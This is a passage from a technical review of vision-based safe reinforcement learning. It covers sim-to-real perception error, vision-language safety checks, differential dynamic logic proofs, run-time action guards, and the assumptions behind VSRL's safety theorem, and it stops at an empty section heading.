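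Oh and colleagues used the same idea to locate a camera before it inspects a parked aircraft. They rendered a model of an Airbus A320 from random points inside a box of 3 by 3 by 1 metres. They covered the aircraft, the ground and the background with a stock picture of scattered jigsaw pieces, which they recoloured, moved and stretched for every image. After training on 4,000 of these images, the network located the camera in 73 photographs of real A320s with a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, of 0.16 to 0.24 metres, depending on the scene. Always guessing the middle of the box would give an error of about 1.26 metres if the camera positions were spread evenly. So the network did learn to use the aircraft's shape, even though the surfaces in its training images looked nothing like a real aircraft's.

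On synthetic images, though, the error was only 0.065 to 0.085 metres. The table below compares this gap with results from Dolgov and from *G2G* (2026), which estimates camera poses using the known layout of a camera rig. None of these networks trained on real images of its task.

| Study | Quantity | Error on synthetic images | Error on real images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, scene 1 | Camera position | 0.085 m | 0.237 m | 2.8 |
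| Oh and colleagues, scene 2 | Camera position | 0.065 m | 0.16 m | 2.5 |
| Oh and colleagues, scene 3 | Camera position | 0.065 m | 0.20 m | 3.1 |
| *G2G* | Position | 0.305 m | 1.206 m | 4.0 |
| Dolgov, soft light | Spacecraft rotation | 0.32 rad | 1.17 rad | 3.7 |
| Dolgov, harsh light | Spacecraft rotation | 0.32 rad | 1.53 rad | 4.8 |

Dolgov deliberately chose a simple estimator, and its error of 1.53 radians (88 degrees) is not far from the 2.21 radians expected from random guessing. Stronger estimators make smaller errors, but the ratio of their error on real images to their error on synthetic ones isn't reliably smaller. Dolgov lists the ten best entries in a 2019 spacecraft competition, whose errors were 2.7 to 40 times as large on real images as on synthetic ones. The competition ranked entries by their error on synthetic images. The winner's error was 40 times as large on real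 images, where it ranked third.

The worst results were for strawberry picking. Son and colleagues trained three networks only on images from their simulated farm, with randomized lighting and plant shapes, and tested them on 1,000 real photographs. No estimate was within 1 centimetre and 20 degrees of the true position and rotation. The 1-centimetre limit is strict, and even the best network trained on real photographs missed it most of the time. But that limit does not explain the rotation errors, which averaged over 90 degrees for all three networks.

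When photographs replaced a tenth of the training images, the best network's average rotation error fell from 92 to 25 degrees. This probably overstates the improvement, because Son and colleagues divided their data by frame and not by video, so test photographs can show the same berries as training photographs, a moment earlier or later. Oh and colleagues found no such benefit with a much smaller set of 36 photographs. An older network they used for comparison did worse when trained on these than on thousands of renderings, with an error of 0.5 metres on new photographs of the same scenes.

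Part of the strawberry gap may come from camera distance rather than realism. The simulated camera was about 0.7 metres from the fruit on average, and the real one was about 0.3 metres away. This mismatch is easy to correct once measured, but Son and colleagues did not test how much it contributed. On SPEED+ the distances match, so the whole gap must come from differences in appearance.

### Guessing the difference in advance

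Randomization works only for the kinds of variation someone thought to include. Dolgov added random brightness, contrast, blur, noise and glare patches to the training images, expecting this to help with harsh sunlight. In the more accurate version of the estimator, the changes reduced the error under soft light from 1.17 to 0.99 radians. Under the harsh lamp, the improvement was no larger than the variation between repeated training runs.

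Tests on synthetic images would not have revealed this. Dolgov also found that more training data and richer image features together cut a simpler version's error on synthetic images from 1.65 to 1.03 radians, but its harsh-light error only from 2.04 to 1.99. In *G2G*, adding noise during training reduced both position and rotation errors on simulated images. On real images, it reduced the rotation error but raised the position error from 1.020 to 1.206 metres.

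Image-to-image translation uses a network to repaint synthetic images in the style of real photographs. It needs photographs from the place of use, but they don't have to be labeled, because each repainted image keeps the label of its synthetic original. *Component-Aware Structure-Preserving Style Transfer for Satellite Visual Sim2Real Data Construction* (2026) stresses that the repainted object must match its original pose and outline for the label to stay correct. If the translation shifts an antenna by five pixels, the label is off by the same amount, and nothing in the data shows the error.

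Chenni and colleagues used repainted images to set the size of the error regions around a network's estimates, without changing the network. When they sized the regions to contain the true pose in 90% of ordinary synthetic images, the regions contained it in only 80.4% of photographs under soft light and 66.0% under harsh light. Sizing the regions with repainted images instead raised these figures to 93.6% and 92.9%, but made the regions much larger. The repainting network had also trained on the test photographs, without their labels, which Chenni and colleagues acknowledge is a favourable setting.

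### Asking a vision-language model instead

A vision-language model takes an image and a text question, and answers in text. It could replace the purpose-trained detector and would need no pasted pictures, and an engineer could ask it about a ladder on the road as easily as about a pedestrian. *ViPlan* (2025) tested such models on yes-or-no questions whose answers together make up a symbolic state. In household scenes, the best models stayed below 90% accuracy on several kinds of question, including whether one thing was next to another and whether something was open. In scenes with stacked blocks, some models did little better than chance at telling whether a block was clear, meaning nothing was on top of it.

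A program can skip that last question and work out "clear" from the answers about which block is on which, but then all of those answers have to be right. *SkillWrapper* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to interpret a robot's camera images, notes that one wrong truth value can make a plan fail. One of its robots had to track 11 such facts. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right in only 31% of images.

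Models have improved a great deal since *ViPlan*, but a test from October 2026 still gave poor results. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) showed two models front-camera images from CARLA with a planned path and asked whether the path was safe. Qwen flagged 4.6% of the unsafe frames and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. Qwen raised false alarms on only 0.3% of the safe paths, so it was evidently answering "safe" almost every time. Neither model was trained for the task, and both received one fixed prompt, so such models could do better. The question is also harder than VSRL's, because the answer is a prediction rather than a position.

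For a braking rule, the purpose-trained detector still seems better, since a guard can add a margin to a position but not to a yes-or-no answer. A vision-language model might be more useful as a second check for unlisted hazards, if it flags far more of them than Qwen did here.

### What a score on synthetic images supports

Let G be the generator's distribution over pairs of an image and its true state, and let e be the distance between the perceived and the true position. Suppose testers draw new pairs from G that played no part in training. The average of e over these pairs is an estimate of

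E_G[e],

the mean error over everything the generator might draw. More test images make the estimate more precise, but it remains an average, and it remains about G.

A detector can have a small mean error and still make large errors on some images. If it is wrong by 5 centimetres on 99% of images and by 5 metres on the rest, its mean error is about 10 centimetres. Testers can instead count the images on which e exceeds ε. If they find none in 5,000, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.06%. For a guard that checks ten images a second, a rate of 0.06% would mean an error larger than ε about once every three minutes. Even this bound wouldn't be valid for the 5,000 images on which Hunt and colleagues check their detector, because they also use those images to choose which version to keep.

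The average error also depends on how often the generator samples each state. Suppose the error is 1 metre at close range and 0.1 metres elsewhere. A generator that draws one image in ten at close range gives a mean error of 0.19 metres, but a robot that spends 80% of its time at close range has a mean error of 0.82 metres. Testers who know how much time the robot will spend at each distance can correct for this, because synthetic labels let them measure the error separately at each distance.

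The same correction is not possible for reflections that the generator never produces. Domain randomization is meant to bring real images within the generator's range, but even if it succeeds, E_G[e], the mean error over the generator's output, barely constrains the error on real images. If images like the real ones make up a thousandth of that output, the mean error on them could be as high as 100 metres when E_G[e] is only 0.1 metres.

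Measuring the error on real images directly requires labelled photographs, which are hard to obtain. Oh and colleagues needed special access to an A320 and a laser scanner to get 73 of them. The photographs are not independent, but even if they were, and all 73 errors were below some ε, errors above ε could still occur in about 4% of images.

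## Using the symbolic state to block unsafe actions

Once the perception map ψ has turned an image into positions, a guard can check each action before the agent takes it. In VSRL, the check is an inequality backed by a computer-checked proof about how the car or robot moves. If ψ is always exact, the guard's safety depends only on the inequality, the plant model behind it and the code that evaluates it.

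### One model for many controllers

A car under computer control is a hybrid system. The computer changes the acceleration at separate moments, while the position and speed change continuously. Hunt and colleagues describe such systems with hybrid programs, a small programming language that includes differential equations. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, teach the language through a series of car models. These are its main statements:

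| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| a := * | Give a any real value |
| ?F | Continue only if F is true |
| x′ = v, v′ = a & F | Let x and v change at these rates for any length of time, while F stays true |

A model for a car at position x and an obstacle at position o has two parts. The first, ctrl, chooses an acceleration:

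a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A and 2Bd ≥ v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv))

Here d = o − x is the gap ahead, v is the speed, A is the greatest acceleration, B is the greatest braking deceleration and T is the longest time between decisions. The program picks any number for a, then discards it unless the car can physically do it and the inequality holds. The second part, plant, starts a clock t and moves the car:

t := 0; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & (v ≥ 0 and t ≤ T)

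As in the earlier stop-sign model, the car cannot reverse, so v ≥ 0.

This controller has no goal and may drive very badly. It allows every acceleration that passes the test, so a proof about it covers every controller whose accelerations always pass it.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a logic for stating facts about hybrid programs. In dL, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of α. The claim that VSRL needs is

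init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, it stays safe no matter how many times it chooses an action and moves. The plant may stop at any time up to T, so the claim also covers the moments between decisions.

### The braking condition

To find the inequality, suppose the car holds acceleration a for T seconds and then brakes fully. In the first T seconds it covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches speed v + aT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aT)²/2B. The gap must be at least the sum:

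d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B.

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives

2Bd ≥ v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

This is the earlier stop-sign inequality with any acceleration a in place of the maximum. Under full braking a = −B, so the last term is zero and the inequality becomes 2Bd ≥ v². The table gives the required gap for a car at 10 metres per second, with B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 0.1 seconds.

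| Action | a (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 2 | 11.414 |
| Coast | 0 | 11.000 |
| Brake at half strength | −2.5 | 10.494 |
| Brake fully | −5 | 10.000 |

Accelerating for one more interval therefore requires an extra 1.414 metres. At 30 metres per second it would require 4.2 metres. Quesel and colleagues point out that no constant margin added to the stopping distance is large enough for every speed.

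The derivation assumes that the car is still moving after T seconds. If partial braking stops it sooner, v + aT is negative and the formula gives too short a stopping distance. With T = 1 second, a car moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 0.5 metres to stop, but the formula gives only 0.4. With T = 0.1 seconds and the same brakes, the shortfall is never more than about 6 millimetres.

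Hunt and colleagues' worked example has this flaw because it applies the formula to every acceleration between −B and A. Quesel and colleagues avoid it by testing the inequality at a = A, whatever acceleration the controller requests, and always allowing full braking. Their version is simple and safe, but it requires a moving car to have 11.414 metres instead of 11 before it can coast. A less restrictive repair would keep the original formula and also require 2|a|d ≥ v² whenever v + aT is negative.

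### Proving the claim offline

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for dL. To establish the claim, it uses an invariant J and proves three statements:

- init → J
- J → safe
- J → [ctrl; plant] J

For the car, J is the earlier stopping condition, v² ≤ 2Bd. To prove the third statement, the prover replaces the differential equations with their solutions, which are polynomials in t. This leaves a claim about inequalities between real numbers. Quantifier elimination can decide any such claim, but its worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. No algorithm can decide every question about hybrid systems, and people often have to guide the prover. Hunt and colleagues avoided much of this work in their cruise-control, goal-finding and pointmesses experiments by using models that other researchers had already verified.

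A failed proof can help an engineer find the right condition. Quesel and colleagues removed the distance test from a stop-sign model and gave the model to KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. KeYmaera produced a counterexample in which a car 23 units before the sign, moving at 986 units per second, passed the sign within a tenth of a second. The unfinished proof also contained the inequality B ≥ v²/(2(o − x)), where o is the sign's position. This rearranges to the stopping condition missing from the model.

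A proof can be useless if the formula does not mean what its author intended. Hunt and colleagues' worked example requires x − o > ε, where x is the car's position, o is the obstacle's position and ε allows for perception error. The car therefore starts beyond the obstacle and can never return to it, because its velocity v is never negative. The property would hold even if the car always accelerated. Defining the gap as o − x corrects this. The mistake probably did not affect the experiments, because the example only illustrates the method.

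Other cases are harder to notice. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control whose plant model only allows speeds up to the limit. The prover can show that the car never exceeds the limit, but it can also show this for a controller that always accelerates, because the model assumes the car cannot speed. A test that no acceleration can pass causes a similar problem, since it leaves no runs in which the car moves. The prover accepts all these proofs because they are logically valid. One useful precaution is to replace the controller with a deliberately unsafe one and confirm that the proof fails.

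### From a proof to a run-time check

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives run-time checks from verified models. The method checks whether the verified controller could have made the choice that the real controller just made. For the car, this means checking whether some run of ctrl ends with the proposed acceleration. The prover reduces this question to plain arithmetic: a must lie between −B and A, and the braking condition must hold. As *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* explains, the computationally intensive reasoning happens offline, and the system does not have to solve differential equations while it runs.

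Hunt and colleagues write this check as a function φ, which takes a symbolic state and an action and returns true or false. They call it the controller monitor.

Mitsch and Platzer also derive a model monitor, which compares the observed motion with the plant model. Full braking at 5 metres per second squared should cut the car's speed from 10 to 9.5 metres per second in a tenth of a second. If the speed is still 9.7, the road may be icy and the proof no longer applies, so the system switches to a fail-safe action. The switch may come too late, because a car decelerating at only 3 metres per second squared needs 16.7 metres to stop, and the guard may already have let it come within 10 metres. The fail-safe action is provably safe only if the real motion can deviate from the model by no more than a known limit. Fulton and Platzer used both monitors in their earlier work, but VSRL uses only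 the controller monitor.

Mitsch and Platzer want an unbroken chain of proofs from the model to the running system. The released VSRL code has a gap in that chain because, according to the documentation of IBM's *vsrl-framework*, engineers often have to translate the proved constraints into Python by hand. If someone typed x − o instead of o − x while translating, the guard would be wrong even though the proof was correct.

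### The guard at each step

During training and use, VSRL repeats the following steps:

1. The policy receives the current image and proposes an action.
2. The detector ψ computes the perceived state from the same image.
3. The monitor φ checks the proposed action in that state.
4. If the action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the guard picks one of the actions that do pass, each with equal probability, and the agent takes that.
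5. The environment returns a reward and the next image.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second, 10.7 metres from the obstacle, and can take any of the four actions in the table above. The policy selects acceleration, which would need 11.414 metres. Coasting would also need more than the 10.7 metres available. The guard therefore picks half or full braking at random, each with probability one half.

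Suppose the car can choose any acceleration from −5 to 2. At a gap of 11 metres, only accelerations from −5 to 0 are safe, and the guard draws one from that range. Hunt and colleagues could describe the safe actions this simply in all their environments. They warn that drawing from the safe set may be difficult when the constraints are more complicated.

Hunt and colleagues prefer to replace an unsafe action with a random safe one, although braking fully every time would be simpler. They expect the more varied outcomes to teach the agent to avoid proposing unsafe actions. If the guard always substituted the same safe action, proposing an unsafe action would have the same result as proposing that safe one, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the unsafe one. Their conclusion seems right, but variance is probably not the main reason. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward,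 and a random safe action is usually worse on average than the best one, so the agent gets more reward by choosing the best safe action itself.

This incentive disappears when only one action is safe. At a gap of exactly 10 metres, the car brakes fully whatever the network proposes, so training does not teach the network to brake there. The guard has to stay in place after training, even if the car never crashed while learning.

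The guard could also draw the substitute action from the policy's probabilities, restricted to safe actions and rescaled to sum to 1. Hunt and colleagues decided against this because the actions would come from a different distribution than the one the agent had learned, which may interfere with training.

### Learning from the whole image

As in FOSSIL, the policy receives the entire image, here in greyscale. In XO, one of the test environments, the guard needs the positions of the agent and of the O symbols the agent must avoid. The agent earns its reward by collecting X symbols, but the policy learns to find these from the pixels. Researchers can therefore reuse a guard for another task with the same hazards but different rewards.

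Hunt and colleagues prove that blocking unsafe actions does not change which safe behaviour is best. Let E be the original environment and E′ the environment with the guard. In E′, an unsafe action has the same effects and the same average reward as a random safe one. For this proof, a policy is safe if it only chooses actions that pass φ.

A safe policy has the same expected reward in E and E′, because the guard never intervenes. Every policy π in E′ also corresponds to a safe policy g(π) in E that behaves the same way as π does in E′. In each state, g(π) takes the probability that π gives to unsafe actions and divides it equally among the safe ones. For example, at the 10.7-metre gap, π might accelerate with probability 0.5, coast with probability 0.3, and brake at half or full strength with probability 0.1 each. Accelerating and coasting are unsafe there, so g(π) divides their combined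 probability of 0.8 equally between the two kinds of braking, raising each from 0.1 to 0.5.

Now let π₁ be an optimal policy in E′ and π₂ the best safe policy in E. If V is the expected total reward of a policy in an environment, then

V(π₁, E′) ≥ V(π₂, E′) = V(π₂, E) ≥ V(g(π₁), E) = V(π₁, E′).

The first inequality holds because π₁ is optimal in E′, and the second because π₂ is the best safe policy in E. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. An optimal policy in the guarded environment, running with its guard, therefore gets as much reward as the best safe policy in the original environment.

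The theorem identifies the best policy but does not guarantee that a learning algorithm will find it. In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues claimed that any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in E would converge to the best safe policy when used with the guard. Their proof does not establish this, because an algorithm could rely on a property of E that E′ lacks. In the published version, they dropped the claim and stated that existing convergence results carry over only if they do not rely on specific properties of the original environment.

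The best safe policy may also be of little use, because a guard that allowed a robot only to stand still would satisfy the theorem. To rule this out, engineers need a separate proof that the robot can still do its task under the safety rules. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) contains proofs that a robot can reach its goal and pass intersections while following its safety rules.

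Anderson and colleagues argue that a guard built before training can limit exploration unnecessarily. Their system, REVEL, updates the guard as the agent learns. It starts with a simple safe policy, improves a neural network with that policy as the guard, then builds a new simple policy that imitates the result and has its own safety proof. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this produced better policies than a fixed guard did.

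Their objection matters little for the braking car, because outside the invariant v² ≤ 2Bd even full braking cannot prevent a crash. No updated guard could safely allow more states. The objection matters more for complicated robots, where the first invariant anyone proves may exclude many safe states.

### The four experiments

Hunt and colleagues compared VSRL with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. VSRL used the same algorithm with the guard added. They tested both in four environments:

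- In XO, the agent gains 1 point for each X it collects, and loses 1 for each O it touches and 0.01 for each step.
- In cruise control, a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal finding, the agent must reach a green circle without touching any red ones, which end the episode.
- In pointmesses, the agent collects messes while avoiding obstacles. Hitting an obstacle removes it and creates new messes, so a reckless agent can make more messes for itself to collect.

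The table gives the median final reward and the median number of unsafe actions over at least four training runs. The preprint and the published version differ only on XO.

| Environment | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO, preprint | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| XO, published version | 10 | 14.5 | 14,108 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
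| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The guard helped most in cruise control. According to *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Environment*, a page in the released code, the reward is at most 1 per step over at most 1,000 steps, so 967 is close to the maximum. The best position is one car length behind the leader, so an agent has to risk a crash to find it. A crash subtracts 10 points and ends the episode, so an agent that crashes early also loses hundreds of points it could have earned later. With the guard, the agent can learn to drive close to the leader without these losses.

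In goal finding and pointmesses, both agents struggled to learn the task, so their similar rewards are only weak evidence that the guard does not reduce reward. Pointmesses was meant to test whether VSRL stays safe when unsafe behaviour is rewarded. But PPO finished with a negative reward, slightly below VSRL's, so it had apparently not learned to earn reward by hitting obstacles. The guard would block those actions whatever their reward, because φ does not depend on the reward. The experiment does not show how much reward VSRL gives up compared with an agent that has learned to exploit collisions well.

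VSRL's zero unsafe actions are more convincing evidence. PPO took thousands, so the environments are dangerous for an unguarded learner, but VSRL took none even at the start of training, when its network had learned nothing. These runs also tested parts of the system that the proof does not cover, such as the detector and the Python version of the constraints.

However, the detector's task was easy. The released code draws its environments from stored pictures of the objects, and IBM trains the detector on similar pasted images, so there was very little distribution shift. The motion was also simple, since the cruise-control code moves the agent according to x′ = v and v′ = a, the same equations as in the plant model.

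Hunt and colleagues report no measured detection error for either version, so readers can't tell how much error the guard withstood. They also don't state whether they counted unsafe actions from the simulator's true positions or from the output of ψ. If they used ψ, both the guard's check and the count would omit any obstacle that the detector missed. A more informative experiment would count crashes from the true positions, run the guard once with those positions and once with ψ, and repeat the comparison with increasingly degraded images.

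## The safety proof and its assumptions, one by one

VSRL comes with a theorem that the agent stays safe throughout training and use if four assumptions hold. The theorem applies to the positions that the detector ψ outputs, which can differ from the real positions that determine whether the agent crashes. Adding a margin and a fallback action can extend the proof to the real positions, but the extended proof requires a limit on the detector's errors that holds for every image.

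### The four assumptions

Hunt and colleagues assume that:

1. the detector places every safety-relevant object within ε of its true position, so that ‖ψ(s)ᵢ − oᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each object i in each image s, where oᵢ is the true position;
2. the initial states are safe, and an agent that has taken only safe actions always has at least one safe action left;
3. the plant model is correct up to simulation;
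4. the controller model, ctrl, is correct up to simulation.

Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that image s′ follows image s after action a. The plant model is correct "up to simulation" (a term from logic, unrelated to simulators) if, whenever T(s, a, s′) > 0, the model can reach ψ(s′) from ψ(s) under a. The model may include motions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. For example, a model in which pedestrians can move at up to 10 metres per second is correct in this sense, although it makes the car drive more cautiously. A model that limits them to 2 metres per second is incorrect because people can run faster than that.

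For ctrl, the condition is that every action the agent takes is one that ctrl permits in the perceived state. Hunt and colleagues evidently mean only the actions that the guard lets through, and they note that the guard makes this condition true if the model is accurate. Taken literally, their wording covers every physically possible action, and the condition would then fail almost everywhere, since an unguarded car can accelerate towards a wall.

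In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues called all four assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems to satisfy". In the published version, they called the limit on detection errors a strong assumption, because no method then existed for verifying that a detector's errors stay below ε, and there was no compelling evidence that such errors cover all the ways modern detectors fail. They kept it because nobody can guarantee safety without some limit on the vision system's errors. They still considered the two modelling assumptions reasonable, since engineers often have accurate models of the machines they control, and the model only has to be accurate where safety is at stake. The published version is much more realistic about detectors, but it does not mention that the assumptions also conflict with each other.

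### The induction

The proof reuses the invariant J from the offline proof, which follows from init, implies safe and survives each round of ctrl and plant.

Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the images the camera captures. The perceived state ψ(s₀) satisfies init, so it satisfies J. Now suppose ψ(sₖ) satisfies J. The agent acts, and the camera captures sₖ₊₁. This transition happened, so its probability is not zero. The two modelling assumptions then imply that ctrl followed by plant can lead from ψ(sₖ) to ψ(sₖ₊₁). Since ctrl followed by plant preserves J, ψ(sₖ₊₁) satisfies J too. By induction, every perceived state satisfies J and is therefore safe.

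Each step is valid, but none involves a true position or ε. The preprint lists all four assumptions as premises of the theorem, but its proof uses only the safe start and the correctness of the models. The published version states the theorem with only those two premises.

This theorem proves little about the real car. Suppose ψ maps every image to the same state, in which the car is parked far from any obstacle. This state satisfies init, and the plant model can lead from it back to itself because a differential equation in a hybrid program may run for zero seconds. Both premises hold, so the perceived car is always safe, as the theorem states. But the guard approves every action, and the real car can drive into a wall. The limit on detection errors would rule out this detector, so a proof about the real car has to use that limit.

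### From the perceived gap to the true gap

VSRL's test environments show the scene from above, so the detector has to locate both the car and the obstacle. If each position can be wrong by ε, the gap between them can be wrong by 2ε. (A camera mounted on the car only has to locate the obstacle, which reduces the maximum error to ε.)

With ε = 0.25 metres, the true gap may be 11.1 metres when the perceived gap is 11.6. At 10 metres per second, the braking condition requires a gap of 11.414 metres for acceleration, so a guard that uses the perceived gap lets the car accelerate. If the true gap is 11.1 metres, a tenth of a second later the car has 10.09 metres left and needs 10.40 to stop.

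The remedy is to subtract 2ε from the perceived gap before checking it. For the car from the previous section, with the same brakes and the same tenth of a second between decisions, this gives:

| Action at 10 m/s | True gap needed (m) | Perceived gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 11.414 | 11.914 |
| Coast | 11.000 | 11.500 |
| Brake at half strength | 10.494 | 10.994 |
| Brake fully | 10.000 | 10.500 |

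In their worked example, Hunt and colleagues subtract a margin of ε from the gap. They assume there that the perception error is at most ε/2, but their list of assumptions allows an error of up to ε. An engineer who measured ε as the list defines it and used the example's formula would leave only half the necessary margin.

The assumption also sets no limit on errors in speed, which VSRL takes from a separate sensor. If the speedometer shows 10 metres per second when the car is doing 10.2, the car needs 10.4 metres to stop instead of 10, and the extra 0.4 metres uses up most of the half-metre margin. At 30 metres per second, the same 2% error adds 3.6 metres.

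If the rule for perceived states requires a gap of more than 2ε, the theorem and the error limit imply that the true gap is never zero. This would be a real guarantee if the theorem's premises were true, but ordinary detection errors make the premise about the plant model false.

### Jitter between frames

Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from a wall, and the detector reports a gap of 5.5 metres in one image and 4.5 metres in the next. Both readings are within the half-metre error limit. But in the plant model, a car with zero speed stays where it is, so the gap cannot change from 5.5 metres to 4.5. The plant model is therefore not correct up to simulation, and the induction fails at the second image.

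The assumptions can all hold at once if the detector's error never changes. If a detector always reports half a metre too much, the perceived car moves exactly as the real one does, and the margin covers the difference. Errors that change with the light, the viewing angle or the background violate the premise that the two move alike, even when the errors are small.

Adding jumps of up to 1 metre to the plant model would make it correct again, but the proof would then fail because the model would have no useful invariant. It would allow the gap to shrink by a metre at every image, so after five images the parked car could be touching the wall. Real jitter does not accumulate, because every reading is within half a metre of the same true gap, but a model can represent this only if it has separate variables for the true and the perceived gap.

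VSRL does not include a model monitor, which would compare observed and predicted motion at run time. Jitter also limits how much adding one could help. On the icy road from the earlier example, the car travels only 1 centimetre further in the first tenth of a second than the model predicts. A monitor that used camera positions would have to detect that difference among jumps of up to a metre. The speedometer would be much more useful, since by then the actual and predicted speeds differ by 0.2 metres per second.

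### When no action passes

With exact perception, the braking car always has a safe action, because every action the guard permits leaves enough room to stop, so full braking passes the next check. If perception is imperfect, the car can reach a state in which no action passes the guard's check.

Suppose the car is moving at 10 metres per second with a true gap of 11.2 metres, and the detector reports 11.7. Coasting requires a perceived gap of 11.5 metres, so the guard permits it, correctly, since the true gap exceeds the 11 metres needed. A tenth of a second later the true gap is 10.2 metres, and the detector reports it exactly. Full braking now requires a perceived gap of 10.5 metres, so the guard rejects every action, including full braking, even though braking would stop the car 0.2 metres before the obstacle.

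VSRL's algorithm replaces an unsafe action with a random draw from the safe ones, so it does not specify what to do when there are none, as in this case. Removing the margin does not solve the problem, because full braking would fail even the original check if the detector reported 9.9 metres instead of 10.2. Hunt and colleagues avoid the case only by assuming that a safe action always exists, which is a much stronger assumption for a guard that works from noisy positions than for the car itself.

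### Missed objects and phantoms

A missed obstacle is more dangerous than a misplaced one. Hunt and colleagues explain in the preprint's appendix that the guard checks an action against each hazard in the detector's list. If there is only one obstacle and its heatmap peak is 0.49, just below the detector's threshold, the list is empty. A rule about every hazard on an empty list is automatically true, so every action passes.

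A single missed detection can leave the car unable to stop in time. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the true gap to the obstacle is 11 metres, and the detector misses the obstacle in one frame. If the policy accelerates, the gap in the next frame is 9.99 metres, but the car now needs 10.40 metres to stop.

This does not contradict the theorem, because a missed object has no reported position and so the error assumption is false. But it affects how engineers should measure ε, since if they compare positions only for the objects the detector found, ε may be a few centimetres even for a detector that regularly misses obstacles.

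In the preprint, Hunt and colleagues assume a known upper limit on the number of objects. This limit cannot reveal a missed object, because a list that omits one still satisfies it. Knowing the exact number would let the guard brake whenever the list was too short, but nobody knows how many obstacles are on the next stretch of road. Remembering earlier detections, as with the pedestrian who walks behind the van, helps only with obstacles the detector has already found.

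The opposite error is a phantom, an obstacle that the detector reports but that does not exist. The error assumption only concerns real objects, so it permits any number of phantoms. If a phantom appears 5 metres ahead of a car moving at 10 metres per second, no action passes the safety check. Braking hard poses no danger from the phantom, but it may cause a collision from behind.

### Timing and commands

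The assumption about ctrl is the easiest to satisfy because the guard enforces it. The car must still carry out the approved action, and the next decision must come within T seconds.

Suppose the computer misses one deadline and the car accelerates for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1. A car that starts at 10 metres per second then needs 12.86 metres to stop, but the guard only checked for 11.414. Slow detection should rarely cause a missed deadline, since Hunt and colleagues report that CenterNet processes between 52 and 142 images per second. Brakes that take time to reach full strength are a more likely problem. If they do nothing for the first 0.3 seconds, the car travels about 3 metres that the plant model leaves out.

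### A repaired argument

The following argument builds on the published proof but does not appear in either version of the paper. It runs the induction over the true state and uses perception only to decide which actions to allow.

For each image, let U be the set of all states that the true state could be, given the error limit. If the detector reports a gap of 11.7 metres, U contains all gaps from 11.2 to 12.2. The guard permits an action only if it is safe for every state in U. It also has a fallback, such as full braking, which it permits whatever the image shows. The argument needs four premises:

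- The true initial state satisfies J.
- The true state is always in U.
- The true state moves as the plant model allows.
- From any state that satisfies J, the fallback preserves J.

Suppose the true state satisfies J when the camera captures an image. If the agent takes an action that passed the check, that action is safe for every state in U, including the true one, so J still holds at the next image. If the agent uses the fallback, J still holds by the last premise. The true state therefore satisfies J at every image, and because J implies safe, it is safe at every image. The offline proof covers the moments between images.

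Jitter is now harmless, because no premise requires the perceived state to move like a physical object. The car with a true gap of 10.2 metres also has a fallback. No action passes the check, so it brakes and stops 0.2 metres short. The guard cannot confirm from the current image that braking is safe, but it can rely on braking because the earlier decisions kept the car in a state from which braking works.

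A guard that remembers the earlier reading can confirm that the gap is enough for full braking. That reading was 11.7 metres, so the true gap was between 11.2 and 12.2. After the car coasts 1 metre, the gap must be between 10.2 and 11.2. The new reading puts it between 9.7 and 10.7, so it must be between 10.2 and 10.7. This uses the plant model to narrow down the state, so an error in the model can now make the guard wrong about where the car is as well as how it will move.

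The repair has limits. If the detector can miss an obstacle completely, U must include states with an obstacle wherever one could have gone unseen. When that includes the road just ahead, only the fallback passes, and the car never starts moving. Some systems also lack a simple fallback. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car stopped on a motorway can be hit from behind.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) contains a closely related result for systems with limited control inputs. It defines a set of estimated states and proves that whenever the estimate is in this set, the true state is in the safe set. It also proves that at least one safe controller exists throughout the set, whereas VSRL has to assume that a safe controller exists.

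Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used a real quadcopter to test acting on a whole set of possible states. The quadcopter had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a small box around the pad's centre. A neural network turned each position estimate into an ellipsoid meant to contain the true position. The quadcopter landed if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of the required size; otherwise, it moved and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 runs, while a version that treated each estimate as almost exact failed in 9 out of 10.

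The same experiment shows that the premise about U can fail much more often when sensor timing changes. In a separate test with the camera settings used for training, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements, making the landing rule's main premise false in those cases. When Sun and colleagues increased the delay between the camera and the other sensors, without changing the landing rule, the rate rose to 11.05%.

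### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

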